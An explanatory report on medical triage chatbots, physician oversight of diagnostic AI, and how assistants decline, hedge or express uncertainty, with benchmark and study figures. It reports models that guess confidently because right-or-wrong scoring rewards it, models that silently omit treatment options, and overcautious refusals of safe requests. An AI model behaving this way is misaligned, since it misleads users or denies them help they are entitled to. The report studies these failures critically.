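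Newer models were not consistently safer. The newer Gemini Pro model was 25 percentage points more accurate overall than its predecessor, but its emergency recognition rate was 3.6 points lower. The newer Claude Sonnet model was 5.4 points less accurate than its predecessor, but its emergency recognition rate was 7.1 points higher. Each chatbot was tested on only 28 emergencies, so these changes in recognition amount to one or two cases. Still, they show why overall accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a triage chatbot, since it can rise while the number of missed emergencies stays the same or grows.

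OpenAI has since changed its product, so the January results may not apply to the current version. The company says that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users, does about as well as its best models on OpenAI's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In July 2026, it began letting US users connect their medical records (OpenAI, 2026, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*).

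Access to records could reduce unnecessary appointments, given how much test results helped in the January study. It might help less with missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the two difficult emergencies in 56.2% of responses when it had test results and vital signs, and in 46.9% when it did not.

### Why a disclaimer corrects neither error

A common safeguard is a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models include one by asking them 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to consult a physician.

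The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure is an average of four models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

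Flathers, Noorily and colleagues provide more recent figures for mental health in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026). They sent 41 models questions about 19 cases, with each question written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient, and collected 35,055 answers. A language model checked the answers for disclaimers and for advice to see a professional, and 11% of the answers contained a disclaimer. The table shows results for some of the newest models when the patient was asking.

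| Model | Advises seeing a professional | States that it is not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |

Disclaimers remain rare in most of these models, but advice to see a professional is almost universal. Half of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. This suggests that developers' choices matter more than any general trend.

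Sharma and colleagues see the decline as a danger and want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. They may be right that people trust a fluent answer too much, but they did not test whether a disclaimer changes what people do. It may not improve triage, because a sentence that appears in every answer doesn't help users tell whether their own case is urgent. If a chatbot wrongly tells an asthma patient to wait a day, adding that it is not a doctor doesn't correct the advice. If users ignored the disclaimer, both kinds of error would stay as they were. If they took it as a reason to see a doctor, the 700 people in the earlier example who could have stayed at home would all make appointments.

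Advice to see a professional has the same weakness when it appears every time. Two of the 19 cases that Flathers and colleagues used were controls: a person grieving a spouse who had died three weeks earlier, and a person under ordinary stress. A model that recommends a professional in nearly 100% of answers must be recommending one to these people too. Some of this advice may be conditional, such as to seek help if the grief persists. The automated check also probably overcounted, since it found such advice in 85% of a sample of 200 answers and human reviewers found it in 74%. Still, the useful part of a referral is how soon to go, where to go, and which changes should make the person go sooner. The adaptable disclaimer that Sharma and colleagues propose would help with triage only if it included that information.

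The same models also leave things out without saying so. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models named it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79%. Patients are therefore unlikely to hear about the drug unless they already suspect that one exists and ask. The omission would matter less if a prescriber were certain to see the patient next.

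### AMIE and the physician who decides later

Google has tested a design in which a physician sees every case. A version of its experimental system AMIE interviews the patient without giving individual advice, then passes a summary to a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, called g-AMIE, which runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

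The g-AMIE system first asks about symptoms, medicines and medical history. It then forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it keeps from the patient, and asks further questions to narrow the list. Finally, it summarizes the patient's answers so that the patient can correct any mistakes. A second program checks every reply for individual advice, meaning a diagnosis or any treatment, test or referral tailored to the patient. It can rewrite a reply up to three times. When one patient asked whether the problem might be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

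The physician later receives the full conversation, a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. The physician can edit and send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis or plan until the physician does one of these.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios by text chat. Each scenario went to g-AMIE, to one of 20 primary care physicians with little experience of independent practice, and to one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The human clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice. The overseeing physicians did not know who had conducted each interview.

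| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

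The comparison probably underestimates the human clinicians. Physicians learn to form and discuss a diagnosis while they take the history. Vedadi and colleagues asked them to stop doing this, gave them no training for the change, and had them work by text chat. The researchers acknowledge this and warn against using the results to judge how clinicians perform in ordinary practice. The results are stronger evidence that a language model can take a thorough history without sharing its conclusions. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

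Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a complete text consultation. This saving is useful but smaller than one might expect, given that software did the entire interview. The figure also comes from comparing two separate studies. Reviewing g-AMIE's long notes took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' notes, and a follow-up consultation would use up some of the time saved.

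When physicians reviewed g-AMIE's work, their edits improved its diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. Independent evaluators judged that the physicians had not made the right edits to 43% of the messages to patients. The physicians did reliably correct details that g-AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up care. The main reason to include physicians in this design may be that a licensed professional must be legally responsible for the decision.

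The delay is a problem for seriously ill patients. Telling a patient to go to the emergency department counts as individual advice under the study's definition, so a strict version of the rule would withhold it until a physician opened the file. The overseeing physicians complained that they had too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. A clinic using this design would need to exempt emergency advice from the rule or have someone check new cases within minutes.

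Google and a Boston hospital took a more cautious approach when they tried AMIE with real patients before urgent care visits. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that a physician watched every chat live, with instructions to interrupt if the patient was in danger, became very distressed by the conversation or asked to stop, or if the chat might cause harm. Live supervision removes the delay before a physician reviews the chat, but also the saving in physician time. Vedadi and colleagues describe an approach between the two, used for Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. Mo excludes high-risk conversations, and a general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes.

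### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI on a narrower task, in which the software decides routine cases and a physician handles the rest. The state has temporarily relaxed some of its rules so that the company Doctronic can use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible. A clinician has already chosen the drug, so the software only judges whether the patient should continue taking it.

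If the AI does not clear a renewal request, the patient can have a free video visit with a physician, according to Medical Economics (2026). A chatbot that only advises seeing a doctor leaves the patient to find one and pay for the visit. A Doctronic renewal costs $4, which the company says covers checking the patient's identity and retrieving medical records.

The agreement requires physicians to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when this review was still under way. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription that a physician would have handled differently. Some of those disagreements may have been minor,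 and physicians can also be wrong when they approve a renewal.

The agreement rate may also be inflated. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and if they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, some may have followed it. A better test would have outside physicians decide the same requests without seeing the AI's recommendations. Utah has started an independent review.

Reviewing the first 250 patients can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If none of them received a dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 dangerous ones. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, physicians would have to review about 3,000 patients without finding a dangerous renewal.

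The software can also escalate only the problems it detects. A patient may forget to mention a new drug or a recent hospital stay, and a request that looks routine would then go through without a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the health record kept by the patient's regular clinic, and compares this with the information clinicians usually have when renewing prescriptions. That is a fair way to judge whether the AI is worse than current practice, but a clinician who knows the patient may notice an omission that neither the record nor the request reveals.

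## How general assistants decline to answer or express doubt

A general assistant may get questions about a drug, a tax form and a broken laptop within the same hour. It has no tested score threshold for each kind of question, and usually no expert to take the questions it declines. If its answer is likely to be wrong, the outcome depends on how it words the reply and what the user does next.

### Declining, asking, hedging and handing over

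OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. An assistant could respond in four ways:

- decline, by replying that it can't answer
- ask a clarifying question, such as what name is on the label
- answer with stated doubt, by naming the likeliest drug and warning that the label is unreadable
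- hand the question over to a person, such as a pharmacist, or to a tool

OpenAI recommends asking a clarifying question. It considers it a violation to reply with a flat "I can't answer that" or to guess ibuprofen without a warning about the label.

Few of the clinical systems described so far can ask for missing information. The nearest equivalent is the retinal camera software that requests another photograph when the first is too dark. Assistants can ask about anything, but each question takes up the user's time. OpenAI's guidance is to look first for the missing fact in the conversation or on the web, and to weigh the inconvenience of asking against the harm of a wrong assumption. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume they mean the city in New York and say so. If someone wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, it should ask what he is like,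 because a generic card would be of little use.

Handing over a task works best when the recipient is a tool. OpenAI uses the example of an MD5 hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from a text. A language model can recall the hash of a common word but will almost certainly get that of an unusual one wrong, so it should leave the calculation to a program. An assistant that can run the program can defer to it fully, but when deferring to a person, it can usually only recommend someone.

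### Where the confidence signal comes from

To choose among these responses, an assistant must estimate whether its answer is right. It can base this estimate on the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B.

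These probabilities can be very well calibrated before a developer trains the model to be an assistant. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI found an average gap between probability and accuracy of 0.7 percentage points before this training and 7.4 points after it, on a set of exam questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests two reasons for this kind of overconfidence: fine-tuning often concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are right.

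Token probabilities are harder to use when the answer is free text, because they measure how likely a wording is, not how likely a claim is to be true. "September 30" and "the last day of September" split the probability between them even though they mean the same thing. Token probabilities are also harder to use when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning may make one answer token almost certain even if it contains a mistake several paragraphs earlier.

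A second signal is agreement across repeated samples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Software that compared the attempts could have replaced them with "I don't know". Farquhar and colleagues (2024) grouped sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary, so that two wordings of one date count as agreement.

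Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and it misses errors that a model makes consistently. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The correct answer is 1, so a majority vote would have produced a wrong answer that appeared to have some support. A related model that spells the word out letter by letter gets it right, which suggests that improving how the model answers was a better remedy for this error than having it abstain more often.

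The third signal is the confidence a model states in words or as a percentage. It is the easiest to obtain, but it has performed poorly in medical studies. In the psychiatric triage study, chatbots were highly confident even about the emergencies they missed. In the study of spinal scan reports, a classifier that used the model's internal activity was much better calibrated than the model's written estimate.

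That contrast suggests a model can contain better information about its own reliability than its answers express. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their internal activity differed between solvable and unsolvable problems, but they often answered the unsolvable ones anyway. A user who sees only the text has no access to this internal activity, although the model's developers do.

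### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and his co-authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain confident errors in two steps. The first concerns initial training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. This holds even if the text contains no errors. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these mistakes, but it would imitate the text very badly.

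Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers compete on tests that discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score below a reasonable answer that contains a false claim.

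Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it declines the other 30 and about 76 if it guesses, but guessing also gives its users about 24 false answers. A developer who selects models by this score will choose the one that guesses.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

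*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. In the example above, the model that guesses would now score 76 − 72, or 4, while the one that declines would still score 70.

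This is Chow's rule in another form, with *t* equal to 1 minus the penalty for rejecting a case. Kalai and colleagues add the requirement that tests state the threshold. Without it, one could defend either a cautious model or a bold one as behaving correctly, and developers would argue about the right penalty. They also want the change made in the main benchmarks that developers already compete on, because an extra test for false answers would have little influence alongside a dozen that reward guessing.

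The paper analyses incentives and doesn't show that new scoring rules would produce more honest models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by researchers at MIT, provides some experimental support for that idea. It reports that training reasoning models with right-or-wrong rewards often worsens calibration and increases false answers on other kinds of question. Its alternative has the model state its confidence as a number, then subtracts from the reward the square of the difference between that number and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

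If a model makes a guess that has a 20% chance of being right and claims 90% confidence, its average reward is −0.45. If it states 20% confidence, the average is +0.04. The reward therefore still favours attempting an answer, but with an honest statement of how uncertain it is. A user or another program could then apply whatever confidence threshold suited the task. In the researchers' experiments, this training improved both accuracy and calibration.

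### Tests that include questions a model should not answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 collections of questions, many of which have no definite answer. Some of these concern things nobody knows, while others rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or depend on facts that have changed. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

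Fine-tuning models for reasoning made them worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. We would expect this from Kalai's argument, because that training usually rewards a correct final answer and gives no credit for recognizing that a problem is unsolvable. But all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is better evidence about that training method than about the assistants people use now.

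More current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions in business, law, health, software and other fields. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores each model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of correct ones, with no penalty for declining. This scoring corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai's formula. The company also reports a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering partially.

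When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, where the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which means it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions and scored about −10.

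By late 2026, models had become much more accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. In September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 on an earlier set of questions. Easier questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because the newer set leaves out questions that had become too easy, and removing them lowered most models' scores.

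Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply that it answered 12% of all questions wrongly and gave no complete answer to about 9%. Even the highest-scoring model gave a wrong answer more than half the time when it lacked the right one. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had a hallucination rate of only 4%, but neither had one of the three highest net scores, so each can have answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly.

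At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to few hallucinations, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions mainly to more correct answers. Anthropic's newest model now leads on correct answers, and Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates. A low hallucination rate means little without the coverage. For example, LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it is very small, has the next lowest rate, at 8%.

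The best model depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2's results with those of a hypothetical cautious model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Claude Fable 5.2 (79% right, 12% wrong) | Cautious model (60% right, 1.6% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 | 60 |
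| 1 | 0.5 | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −29 | 46 |

The first model suits someone preparing for a quiz, and the second suits someone looking up a drug dose without checking it. The last two rows may somewhat underrate the first model, which might have declined more questions if its instructions had stated the higher penalty. A test like the one Kalai proposes would directly measure whether stating the penalty has that effect.

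### How people respond to expressed doubt

A well-calibrated warning helps only if it changes what the reader does. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of the search engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

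Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that language models rarely expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. They also found that the human ratings developers use to train assistants were biased against answers that express uncertainty. If developers train models on a preference for confident answers, the models will learn to leave out the warnings that helped Kim's participants.

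*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared models' accuracy with people's estimates of it. People overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more realistically and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The method depends on the model's internal confidence tracking its accuracy, so it would not help with errors the model makes with high confidence.

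Giving readers something to check may help with those errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers if the reply included sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. This fits the pilot study of guided deferral, in which people could compare the model's reasons with the scan report.

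Expressing doubt can also do harm if the doubt is misplaced or changes what people look for. Clinicians in the Michigan study became more reluctant to treat a condition after reading that the model had abstained. The experiments with assistants mostly used questions with a single correct answer, which makes this side effect harder to detect.

### Needless refusals and habitual hedging

Assistants also decline questions they could answer, often because a harmless request resembles a dangerous one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) tests for this mistake with 250 safe questions, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has stopped responding. With its original instructions, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. That model is long out of date, but it shows how overcautious a developer can make a model when its tests don't measure needless refusals.

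Users need to respond differently to a safety refusal than to an admission of ignorance. They can rephrase a harmless request that was refused, but they need another source for an obscure fact the assistant does not know. A vague "I can't help with that" leaves them to guess whether the assistant is unwilling or unable to answer. Benchmarks can also blur this difference. AA-Omniscience, for example, has no penalty beyond the lost point for declining a question the model could have answered.

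Hedging is a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. If it hedges on 900 answers, including 93 of the wrong ones, about one in ten hedged answers is wrong, barely more than the average for all answers. A user who checked every hedged answer would do 900 checks to find 93 mistakes. If the assistant instead hedges on 150 answers, including 70 of the wrong ones, nearly half of the hedged answers are wrong, and the user would find 70 mistakes in 150 checks. Hedging less leaves 30 errors without a warning instead of 7, but it makes the warnings worth acting on.

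The parallel with alert fatigue makes it likely that users learn to ignore constant hedges, but the experiments described above measured people's first reactions, not their habits after months of use. Kim's results might therefore overstate how much "I'm not sure, but" helps people who read it several times a day. A company with millions of regular users could test this by varying how often its assistant hedges and tracking how often people open the sources or ask a second question.

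### What developers ask of a model that is unsure

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five core values is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about.

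Under the revised document, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the plausible meanings if it can and seek clarification as needed, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the two versions and judged them similar in practice, so the more detailed advice on uncertainty in the October 2025 version is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

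Under that version, the model should mention doubt whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The duty is stronger when the model is less certain or a mistake would be more harmful. The model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think", avoid percentages unless asked, and leave out minor details it is unsure of. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

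The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge or decline, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points. A model would then score best by answering plainly when it is more than 91% sure, hedging between 56% and 91%, and declining below 56%. If a confident wrong answer scored −10 instead of −3, the model should answer plainly only above about 98%. OpenAI's advice to take more care when the stakes are high is consistent with this, but the model has to judge the stakes from a conversation that may not mention them.

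Examples could fill this gap by showing where the boundaries are. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on rules. It says Claude should admit uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also treats excessive caution as a real failing, with examples that include refusing reasonable requests because of very unlikely harms, giving vague answers and adding unnecessary warnings. Claude should tell users what it won't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so they can look elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, it should always refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information.

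These documents describe intended behaviour, and neither sets a numerical threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In its own compliance tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s and improved on earlier models in honesty and transparency. Because the scores are averaged over the whole Spec, they don't show how often a model expressed doubt when it should have, or did so without reason.
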